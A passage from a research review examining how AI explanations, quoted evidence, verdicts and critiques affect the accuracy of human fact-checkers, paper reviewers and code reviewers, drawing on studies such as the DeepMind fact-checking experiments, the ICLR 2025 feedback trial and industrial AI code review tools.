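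This may be because readers could check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains, in words, everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question. That is harder when the explanation describes a visual pattern in words, and harder still when it covers an advanced physics problem the reader can't solve. This would fit the earlier argument that ratings are more trustworthy when a fault is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But the experiments did not vary how easy the explanations were to check, and the LSAT study also used a newer model than the puzzle study.

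Finding a route is another task in which good advice is easy to recognize. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), explanations that a computer model scored as more useful got higher helpfulness ratings and, in further experiments, led people to take shorter paths. Because the ratings and the paths came from separate experiments, the results indicate which explanations people rate well but not whether someone can tell how much an explanation helped them personally.

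Even when people value material they can check, their usefulness ratings may not indicate whether the AI is wrong. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* named the AI's source documents as the most useful information whether its advice was right or wrong.

### Measuring help directly and training for it

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, showed them a language model's reasons for its own answer, and asked the question again. They counted the reasons as useful if the majority answer among five people changed from wrong to right. Only 18% of the reasons met this standard on a set of yes-or-no questions, and 15% on a set of science questions. They did not ask people for an overall helpfulness rating.

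These shares understate the benefit, because people often had nothing to correct. On the yes-or-no questions, they were right both before and after reading the reasons in 47% of cases, and wrong after reading them in another 35%. The paper describes the reasons in that 35% as misleading, but the category also includes people who had been wrong from the start. Of the questions people first got wrong, they corrected at least a third. The success rate was low mostly because the models, which included GPT-3, answered only 57% to 67% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

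The researchers also asked people whether the reasons had each of eight properties, such as being concise, factually valid or new to the reader. No single property was a good guide to whether the reasons helped people answer correctly. In the statistical model, the chance of a right answer was about 37% after concise reasons and 33% after others. The paper's summary also links novelty to usefulness, but the estimate for novelty alone is slightly in the opposite direction. The chance rose to about 53% when reasons combined six of the properties. The other two, coherence and support for the AI's own answer, did not contribute, and reasons that support a wrong answer well can easily mislead people.

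Joshi and colleagues then trained a small model to write more useful reasons. Testing every attempt on people would have been too expensive, so they rewarded reasons that helped another language model answer similar questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, this reward had an association of 0.23 with usefulness to people, compared with 0.04 for whether the model's own answer was right. After training, the share of useful reasons rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share of people's final answers that were wrong fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. On a test set of 458 questions, that is about 9 more useful reasons and 18 fewer wrong answers, so the evidence of improvement is weak.

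Shu and colleagues tried the idea with a much newer model, Qwen 3.6, and used human decisions in the reward. They collected 21,263 judgments from people who were given hints about which features to look for and asked whether a social media post was written by a person or an AI. They trained a simulator on these judgments to predict how readers would respond to a hint, then trained Qwen to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead to the right decision.

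In a new experiment with 693 people, those who saw these hints were right 63.7% of the time, after adjustment for differences between people and posts. Those who saw hints from a version of Qwen trained on preferences were right 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. The preferences came from an AI judge, which favored hints suggesting a human author for more than 83% of the AI-written posts. People might have chosen better hints than the AI judge did, so the experiment doesn't directly compare training on human helpfulness ratings with training on human accuracy. It also had no group without hints, so it can't show how much the better hints improved on unaided judgment.

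## Which forms of AI assistance make raters more accurate

Most of those experiments compared complete explanations, so it is hard to tell which part helped or misled people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind split one AI's output into parts and showed each group of raters a different combination. The raters checked the facts in a chatbot's answers, a job AI companies pay people to do.

### The task and the AI checker

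The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They invented an example of a typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The researchers also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check the sentences. For each sentence, it listed the factual claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained whether the quotes supported each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran this checker 50 times per sentence, discarded runs with badly formatted output, and used the most common verdict. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

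The checker labeled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters from the recruitment site Prolific, working without AI help, labeled 75.1% correctly, and the majority verdict of several raters was correct for 80.6%. On these figures, a company that wanted the most accurate labels would use the checker alone.

However, on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. This method also leaves people to judge the sentences on which the AI's help is least reliable.

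### Ten versions of the same help

Next, ten groups of raters checked low-confidence sentences. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different combinations of the checker's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters in every group could search the web, and the instructions warned those with AI help that the AI could be wrong.

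| Help shown | Average accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% |

These are averages for individual raters, which is why the unaided figure is lower than the 71.3% for majority verdicts. The five combinations missing from the table also scored slightly above the unaided group.

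Only search results with evidence produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the unaided group, of 6.0 percentage points (p = 0.023). The researchers compared nine kinds of help with that group, and this gain would not pass a standard correction for nine comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Search results with evidence also did significantly better than both the opposing outputs and the verdicts shown with confidence, but their lead over the other combinations, including 4.6 points over search results alone, could be due to chance.

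The gain came mostly from sentences that the checker had judged correctly. On these, raters with evidence were right 79.3% of the time and unaided raters 71.3%. On sentences that the checker had misjudged, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the checker was right 60.5% of the time, the two changes combine as before:

0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5 ≈ 5.8

This matches the 6.0-point gain, apart from rounding.

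The evidence may have done no harm on sentences the checker misjudged because these raters never saw its verdict. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotes could be sound even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. The result therefore shows that raters can use evidence from an AI that reasons badly, but it doesn't show that they can cope with bad evidence.

Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts gained the most accuracy when it was right and lost the most when it was wrong. The researchers repeated this condition with raters who could earn a bonus for accuracy. When the checker was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdicts cut these raters' odds of judging a sentence correctly by about two thirds. Unaided raters with the same bonus correctly judged 67.1% of the sentences the checker got wrong, so cutting the odds by that much would bring accuracy down to about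 40%.

After each sentence, raters who received help also rated that help as "not at all", "somewhat" or "extremely" helpful. Jain and colleagues do not report these ratings, so readers can't compare perceived with actual usefulness. The data would allow an unusually good test because the study included nine kinds of help, known answers and an unaided group.

Participants in *Show me the evidence* treated the evidence behind an AI's fact-check as their most important consideration, whether or not they also saw an explanation. If the DeepMind raters felt the same way, they may have given high scores to the kind of help that worked best. But they may have scored the versions that added a verdict to the evidence just as highly, since those contained the same quotes.

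### Raters with more practice or more to gain

The bonus doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. It did not detectably change overall accuracy, with or without help. But unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the checker had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The advantage of evidence shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 (72.4% compared with 68.9%), which could be due to chance.

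Practice made a bigger difference. By a later round, the same pool of raters had worked on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Without assistance, they judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, slightly more than raters in the earlier round had with evidence. Showing them evidence no longer produced a detectable gain. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

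This makes sense if skilled raters can already find good evidence themselves. The AI's quotes would then help them less, and deferring to a checker less accurate than they are could make their ratings worse. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to practice, and the weaker raters may have left. People could also take part in several of the later experiments, so some of the "unaided" raters may have learned from seeing the AI's help.

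Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. Combining the checker's confident verdicts with majority verdicts from raters who saw evidence was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. However, the ratings with evidence came later, from a more experienced pool. In the final round, the same method reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% with unaided raters, so practice could explain about half of the two-point improvement.

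*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found a similar pattern with judges of very different ability. People judging whether an AI's answers were correct were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw justifications. Language models that judged the answers without first reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justifications. When the models reasoned first, they reached 85.0% without justifications, so the justifications may have replaced reasoning that the models had skipped but that an experienced rater usually does anyway.

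### Source passages and written explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared source material with AI explanations more directly. Eighty people judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half of them were true. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation.

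Overall accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Raters were also much faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half with passages. But the similar overall scores average over a large difference between claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly and those it had misjudged.

| Help shown | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
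|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

On these figures, explanations beat passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only 60.5% of the time, like the DeepMind checker on its low-confidence sentences, passages would beat explanations by about 3 points. This may partly explain why evidence without a verdict did well there.

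People who saw both an explanation and passages spent as long as those who saw only passages, but when the AI was wrong they scored 43%, compared with 54% for passages alone. With 16 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, and so could the improvement over explanations alone. A company still can't assume that showing raters the sources alongside the AI's verdict will protect them from a wrong one.

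Among participants who rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, the most common reason given in their comments was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 answered that a claim about where a man died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Current models make such obvious mistakes less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to catch.

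The passages helped much more than the search results did in the DeepMind experiment, probably because Si and colleagues' unaided raters had no evidence at all, while DeepMind's could look things up. The quality of the search also matters. The ten passages contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the others.

### Code reviewers who started from an AI's list

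Fact-checkers usually receive a specific claim to check, but code reviewers have to find problems anywhere in a program, so AI help can also change where they look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 experienced developers. The researchers planted faults in small programs, from poor documentation to logic errors, and collected 72 reviews. Developers worked unaided, started from a GPT-4 review, or started from a list of every planted fault. The researchers had written that list but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

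| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers assisted by GPT-4 kept 89% of the issues it raised, but they found no more of the planted faults than unaided developers did. The AI would have looked successful if judged by uptake alone. The additional issues it raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at 1.6 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear, for instance, and missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

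GPT-4's reviews already named 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, the same share they found unaided, they would have reported about 71%. That estimate is probably too high, because the faults GPT-4 missed may also be harder for people to find. But developers actually reported only 50%, which suggests that they searched less once they had a list. They also commented on fewer different lines of code, 371 compared with 484 for unaided developers. Strijbos and colleagues suspected the same of the Dresden students who read detailed feedback.

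The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. With only 24 reviews in each condition, GPT-4's help could have changed the share of faults found from 50% to anywhere between about a third and two thirds, within the margin of error. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that an AI review is "counterproductive" as a starting point. That overstates the result on accuracy, since developers found as many planted faults with the AI review as without it, although their reviews became longer.

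Current models find many more bugs than GPT-4 did, so the complete list may now be the more relevant comparison. Developers who received it reported nearly all the planted faults, which shows that they will accept correct criticism. Because the list had no false alarms, it is unclear whether they would also reject wrong criticism. Even this perfect list did not save time, since developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

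Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own. They didn't test this, but other research they describe suggests that order affects attention. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. But Spadini and colleagues found that showing reviewers existing comments led them to notice some kinds of bugs they would otherwise have missed.

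### When people and AI do better together

Helping raters with AI is only worthwhile if they then do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

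The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Two tasks from one experiment show this difference, even though they used the same interface and equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
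|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The DeepMind results fit this pattern. On the low-confidence sentences, where raters already outperformed the checker, evidence made them even more accurate. On the full set of sentences, help made raters more accurate, but still less accurate than the checker.

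The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is an exception to this pattern. People who saw only the AI's answers scored below the AI, so people were probably worse than the AI on their own. Those who also saw its explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points. Explanations that readers can check may therefore let them outperform an AI that is better at the task than they are.

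Across the 106 experiments, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers study these features less and focus instead on how to divide work between people and AI. That may be premature for explanations, because a single average can hide a gain when the AI is right and a loss when it is wrong, as it did in the study by Si and colleagues. The 106 experiments also predate current language models.

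In most of the experiments, the AI and the person both made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance. On average, those combinations did slightly better than people or AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Showing raters evidence without a verdict divides the work in a similar way, because the AI searches for the evidence and the rater makes the judgment.

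### The effect of each feature

The table lists the clearest measurement for each feature. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

| Feature | Measured effect | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence | +6.0 points compared with no help | Sentences on which the checker was unsure; no detectable gain among practiced raters |
| Explanation with a verdict | +26 points when the AI was right, −14 when it was wrong | Deceptive claims, compared with seeing no evidence |
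| Reasoning added to an AI's answer | +24 points | LSAT questions, which contain all the information needed to check the reasoning |
| Confidence | No detectable effect | Average across many tasks, before current language models |
| Arguments on both sides | −14 points when the AI was right, +21 when it was wrong | Deceptive claims, compared with a one-sided explanation |
| Greater length | No improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones | Long and short explanations of answers from three older models |

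Verdicts become more useful as the AI becomes more reliable. Jain and colleagues found that some kinds of help that included verdicts worked better than plain evidence on sentences where the checker was more confident. However, showing evidence when the checker's confidence was low and its verdict when its confidence was fairly high did not improve on using one kind of help throughout. When the checker was confident enough for its verdict to help raters, it was usually more accurate than they were, so using its verdict directly worked better than showing it to raters.

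Nothing in the experiments shows that confidence scores helped raters, although the DeepMind checker's scores were fairly accurate and the raters learned what they meant. Raters who saw verdicts and confidence scores did significantly worse than those who saw evidence. Among practiced raters, the complete output significantly lowered accuracy when it included confidence scores. Without them, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. The difference between these two versions is too small to show that the confidence scores did the harm.

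Compared with a single AI explanation, arguments for and against a claim make people more accurate when the AI is wrong but less accurate when it is right. In the study by Si and colleagues, another group saw GPT-3.5's arguments on both sides of each claim. They scored 56% when its ordinary explanation was wrong and 73% when it was right, compared with 35% and 87% for people who saw that explanation. At those rates, showing both sides would be better than showing the ordinary explanation only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. Showing both sides was no better than showing the passages.

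People who saw both sides often chose the more convincing one, which worked badly when GPT-3.5 invented support for a false claim. Sometimes the model failed to argue its assigned side, and people took this as a sign that the side was weak. A more capable model could argue either side well, which would remove that clue.

The DeepMind version with two opposing outputs also reduced over-reliance, but it made raters more likely to ignore the AI when it was right. Jain and colleagues had not trained the checker to argue for both verdicts. Raters also had twice as much to read as with the next longest kind of help, and some may have stopped paying attention. Short, well-made arguments for both sides might therefore still work, despite this version's low score.

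Length affects cost as well as accuracy. Developers who started from GPT-4's review wrote an average of about 28 sentences, compared with 16 for unaided developers, but didn't report more of the planted faults. In the DeepMind experiment, every kind of help slowed raters, and search results alone took the most time while adding little accuracy. A company with a fixed budget would have to weigh the gain from evidence against the extra ratings it could collect from faster, unaided raters. In the first round, combining several unaided ratings per sentence raised accuracy across the full set by 5.5 points, almost as much as evidence added on the low-confidence sentences.

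## AI feedback in live peer review and code review

Laboratory experiments can use tasks with known answers, but conferences and software companies rarely know the right answers in their daily work. They have records of how thousands of people responded to AI feedback. These records show what people did with the feedback much more clearly than whether it helped them reach the right answer.

### The ICLR 2025 trial

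*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool at ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions and assigned each to about four reviewers. The tool read a submitted review alongside the paper and privately sent the reviewer suggestions about an hour later. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not have the reviewer's scores or try to add new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore it.

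The tool used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were wrong or petty, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked suggestions that only praised the reviewer or repeated the original comment. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups and selected none, half or all of each paper's reviews for feedback. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. About one in six selected reviews received no suggestions, usually because the tool found nothing that needed improving.

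Among reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The two groups are not quite alike, because the first leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. With those included, at least 22.4% of the selected reviews were revised, still 13 percentage points above the control group. But reviewers used fewer than one in five of the 69,836 suggestions, according to another language model that compared the reviews before and after revision.

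| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the review's length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Average length of authors' replies to the review | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The three differences in length are too large to be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign that authors and reviewers were more engaged, perhaps because clearer criticism is easier to answer. Authors may also have written more because the reviews asked for more.

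Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to change at least one of their scores before the authors replied (8.1% compared with 7.5%), but the average score did not change detectably. The difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance. Its margin of error is roughly 1.8 points, with about 3,850 papers in the control group and 7,700 in the other, so the tool could have raised acceptance by about 3 points or had no effect.

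### How people judged the revised reviews

Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. However, the team had chosen these cases from reviewers who received three or four suggestions and used more than 60% of them, so the result shows that reviews usually improved when reviewers took most of the advice. Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organizers' own summary, reports that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases" without mentioning this selection.

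Length may also have influenced the judges, because reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added an average of 80 words. In the NeurIPS experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, padding alone raised a review's rating by 0.56 points out of 7. If one rater scored the padded version and another the original, the padded version scored higher about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padding also raised ratings for qualities with little connection to length, such as how well the reviewer understood the paper (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) and how well the review supported its claims (by 0.31).

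Still, length alone probably does not explain the 89%. The padding added almost 500 words, and if its effect were proportional to length, 80 words would add only about 0.1 points. The ICLR judges also saw both versions together, which makes empty additions easier to spot. But the reviews they compared came from reviewers who had taken most of the advice, so those reviews may have grown by more than 80 words.

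The NeurIPS data also show how noisy such ratings are. Goldberg and colleagues modeled each rating as the sum of the review's quality, the rater's general leniency and random variation. If the variance of quality is set to 1, the variance of leniency was 0.44 for raters with no connection to the paper, and the random variance was 1.47. The reliability of a single rating is therefore

1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1.47) ≈ 0.34

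That limits a rating's correlation with true usefulness to about 0.59, and the raters' shared preference for long reviews could make it much lower. The ICLR team asked the same person to compare two versions, which removes differences in leniency but not the shared preference for length.

### What reviewers thought of the tool

The reviewers were less enthusiastic. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the tool's suggestions and interviewed nine of them. Respondents rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

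| Statement about the AI feedback | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It was relevant | 4.51 |
| I would use such a tool in future | 4.49 |
| Some of it was inappropriate | 4.39 |
| It was useful in peer review | 4.24 |
| It improved my performance | 4.22 |
| It was actionable | 4.22 |
| It was constructive | 3.88 |

Only the ratings for relevance, willingness to use the tool again and having considered a revision (4.59) were significantly above neutral, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing ten statements. The survey is also too small to estimate the usefulness rating precisely. The true average could plausibly be from about 3.8 to 4.7.

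In the interviews, reviewers often described an improvement and then played it down. One said the tool had helped him polish his comments, which grew from about 200 words to 250, but that he didn't think it was very useful. Several found the advice generic. One complained that requests for more detail should come with an explanation of how to provide it. Others disliked being criticized after they had finished, or thought that extra detail could wait until the authors asked for it.

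Chen and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between what the tool did and what reviewers see as their job. Reviewers wanted help with the hard parts, such as finding related work or checking whether an idea was new, but the tool mostly helped with wording. The researchers call it a paradox that feedback can improve a review and still feel unhelpful. The evidence for this paradox comes from the interviews, not the survey, where average ratings for usefulness and improved performance were almost identical. The study did not examine the reviews themselves, so the improvements are self-reported.

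The survey respondents were probably not typical. Chen and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and offered a £5 voucher. In the survey, 56.9% said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the share in the trial. If people who revised also liked the tool more, the survey makes it look more popular than it was. For example, suppose those who revised rated its usefulness 5 and the others rated it about 3.2. That would produce the survey's average of 4.24, but the average would be 3.7 if respondents had revised as often as reviewers in the trial.

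Self-selection could also make the survey understate how much reviewers liked the tool, because people with a complaint have a reason to respond. But most respondents were early in their careers, and less experienced reviewers were more likely to revise (the correlation between experience and revising was −0.30), which again suggests that the full group of ICLR reviewers liked the tool less than the survey indicates.

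The low ratings are consistent with the judges' preference for the revised reviews, because the judges considered whether a report was clearer and more informative, while the reviewers considered whether the tool had helped them evaluate a paper. Training the tool on the reviewers' ratings might lead it to retrieve related papers, while training it on the judges' preferences might lead it to ask for ever more detail.

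### Clearer reviews and more accurate verdicts

Neither study shows whether the tool helped reviewers reach the right verdict, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance. The journal trials of editors' feedback don't show this either, because they measured how editors rated the reviews.

A review can become clearer while its accuracy remains unknown, as in one revision that Thakkar and colleagues quote. A reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The tool suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The questions gave the authors something specific to answer but did not change the reviewer's opinion of the paper.

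Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool's feedback was that the paper appeared to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The reviewer may have wanted this all along, or may have missed the Llama 2 results and then found something else to ask for. The new question is more specific either way, but the original concern was fair only in the first case.

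Feedback about misunderstandings like this seems most likely to correct a verdict, but the tool rarely gave it. To avoid false claims about a paper, the developers had instructed it to comment only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Most of its suggestions were to make vague comments more specific. A newer model might find misreadings more reliably, so the trial is weak evidence of what such feedback could achieve.

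Acceptance rates also can't show whether the feedback improved decisions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 papers, better reviews led a conference to accept 50 strong papers it would have rejected and reject 50 weak ones it would have accepted. It would make 100 more correct decisions with no change in its acceptance rate. A 1.5-point rise in the rate would not by itself show whether the additional papers deserved acceptance. Zou and Thakkar reasonably describe the lack of a significant difference as consistent with their goal of improving discussion rather than arguing for or against papers.

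One small reason for caution is that, among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised were more likely than the others to raise their stated confidence in their assessment. Reviewers chose whether to revise, so the tool may not have caused this. If it did, it made reviewers more confident without any evidence that their assessments had improved.

Conferences can check how consistent their decisions are by having two independent committees review the same papers. NeurIPS did this with a tenth of its submissions in 2014, and the committees disagreed on about 25% of the decisions, according to Thakkar and colleagues. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021. If each paper has a correct decision, one committee must be wrong whenever they disagree, so a 25% disagreement rate means committees are wrong at least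 12.5% of the time on average. The true figure could be much higher because, as with examiners, both committees can make the same mistake.

A conference could use the same design to test AI feedback, giving the feedback to both committees for some papers and to neither for others. Less disagreement between committees on the papers with feedback would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the decisions were better, since the same AI might push both committees toward the same error. Manuscripts with planted flaws would test this more directly.

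### How developers respond to AI comments on code

Code review should be easier to study, because developers can often run the code to find out whether a comment is right. The people who receive AI comments usually wrote the code, but like evaluators, they have to decide whether each criticism is sound.

In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) report several measures for one tool at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They work for ByteDance and built the tool, but their figures are unusually detailed.

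| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Surveyed users who found the tool's reviews valuable | 74.5% of 137 |
| AI comments that human checkers judged correct, in the best week | 75.0% |
| AI comments followed by a change to the flagged code, in the best week | 26.7% |
| The same for comments by human reviewers | 35% to 46% |

The figure of 26.7% covers only Go, one of the company's main programming languages. If three quarters of the comments on Go code were also correct, at least 48 of every 100 were correct but led to no change. Some probably weren't worth acting on. In one case, the tool flagged an unexplained number 100 in a program, in line with the usual style rules for Go, and the developer gave the comment a "dislike". In the survey, slightly more users complained about correct but unnecessary comments (12.4%) than about incorrect ones (10.9%).

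During the first ten weeks, the share of correct comments rose, but developers still changed the flagged code only about 15% of the time. That rate later rose to 26.7%, partly because ByteDance removed rules whose comments developers seldom acted on. Dropping such rules reduces the number of pointless comments, but it could also remove correct warnings that developers are wrong to ignore. Developers changed the code after 31.5% of comments about spelling, but after only 11.5% of comments about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers send their own commands to a database. Warnings about SQL injection were very rare, and some may have been false alarms, so the gap might not mean that developers neglected real flaws. Still, rewarding an AI reviewer whenever developers change the code would encourage it to look for typos.

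The ByteDance team tested the tool on 1,397 code samples with known answers, 767 of which broke a rule. The tool found about 40% of the violations, and about 66% of its comments were correct, as judged by another language model. The test covered the tool alone, so it doesn't show how many more defects developers caught with its help.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI tools in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it was best at finding bugs, because 18.1% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 88.6% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

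The study counted a comment as useful if a person resolved it or said they had dealt with it. Comments were more likely to be useful in this sense if they included a code change that the developer could apply directly, and less likely if they were long. The first result may partly reflect convenience, because a ready-made change is easy to accept. Like the people who had to follow AI-written plans, developers seem to prefer short text when they have to act on it.

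Resolution rates can be much lower. Cynthia and colleagues cite a study by Goldman and colleagues in which about 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at one company accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, and most of those surveyed thought their code had improved. But the average time to finish reviewing a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the tool. In one project the time fell by almost half, so the tool may not have caused the overall increase. Neither the acceptance rate nor the survey shows whether the longer reviews led to fewer bugs.

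### Why an accepted comment may be wrong

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem. A developer may close a discussion so that the code can be merged. They may also rewrite a flagged line for an unrelated reason, which ByteDance's measure would count as a success. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a later change doesn't prove the comment prompted it.

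Even a developer who agrees with a comment can be mistaken. The fix suggested in the "/safedir" critique, for example, would have left part of the flaw in place. Developers may also accept a false complaint because the suggested change looks harmless and arguing would take longer. In the laboratory experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept most of GPT-4's comments but did not find more of the planted faults.

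A comment that developers reject or leave unresolved can still be right. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 of them, developers had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. In 112, developers said the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 they said the AI was wrong. In one of those 67, the AI warned that a change had removed some setup steps, but the steps had never existed. Developers know what their code is meant to do, so their objections are informative, but the researchers did not independently test who was right. Developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so it is unknown why they left the rest unresolved.

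*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reviews what recent industrial studies count as evidence that AI comments are useful. The studies look at whether generated edits reached production, whether and how quickly discussions closed, whether reviewers passed comments on to authors, whether the code changed, and how developers responded. These outcomes don't measure how many defects the comments caught. A company could measure that by randomly withholding AI comments from some code changes and comparing how many bugs people later found in each group. Bugs can take months to surface, and some never do, so the comparison would need many code changes and a long wait.

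## Critics trained on human ratings

Training a critic requires a score for each of thousands of critiques, and waiting for bugs to surface would take far too long. OpenAI has asked people to rate the critiques instead. Its studies of these critics, published in 2022 and 2024, both include tests beyond the ratings.

### Early critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to critique short summaries of stories and articles by imitating critiques that people had written. Ratings played a smaller part in the training. Labelers marked AI critiques as helpful or unhelpful, and the model learned to predict these marks as a "helpfulness score".

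In the main experiment, labelers listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone and others saw up to eight AI critiques, sorted by helpfulness score. Those with critiques found about 50% more faults without taking noticeably longer, though most of the extra faults were minor. A longer list may just contain more false complaints, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that its writer could recognize in other people's lists.

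| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average rating of AI-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

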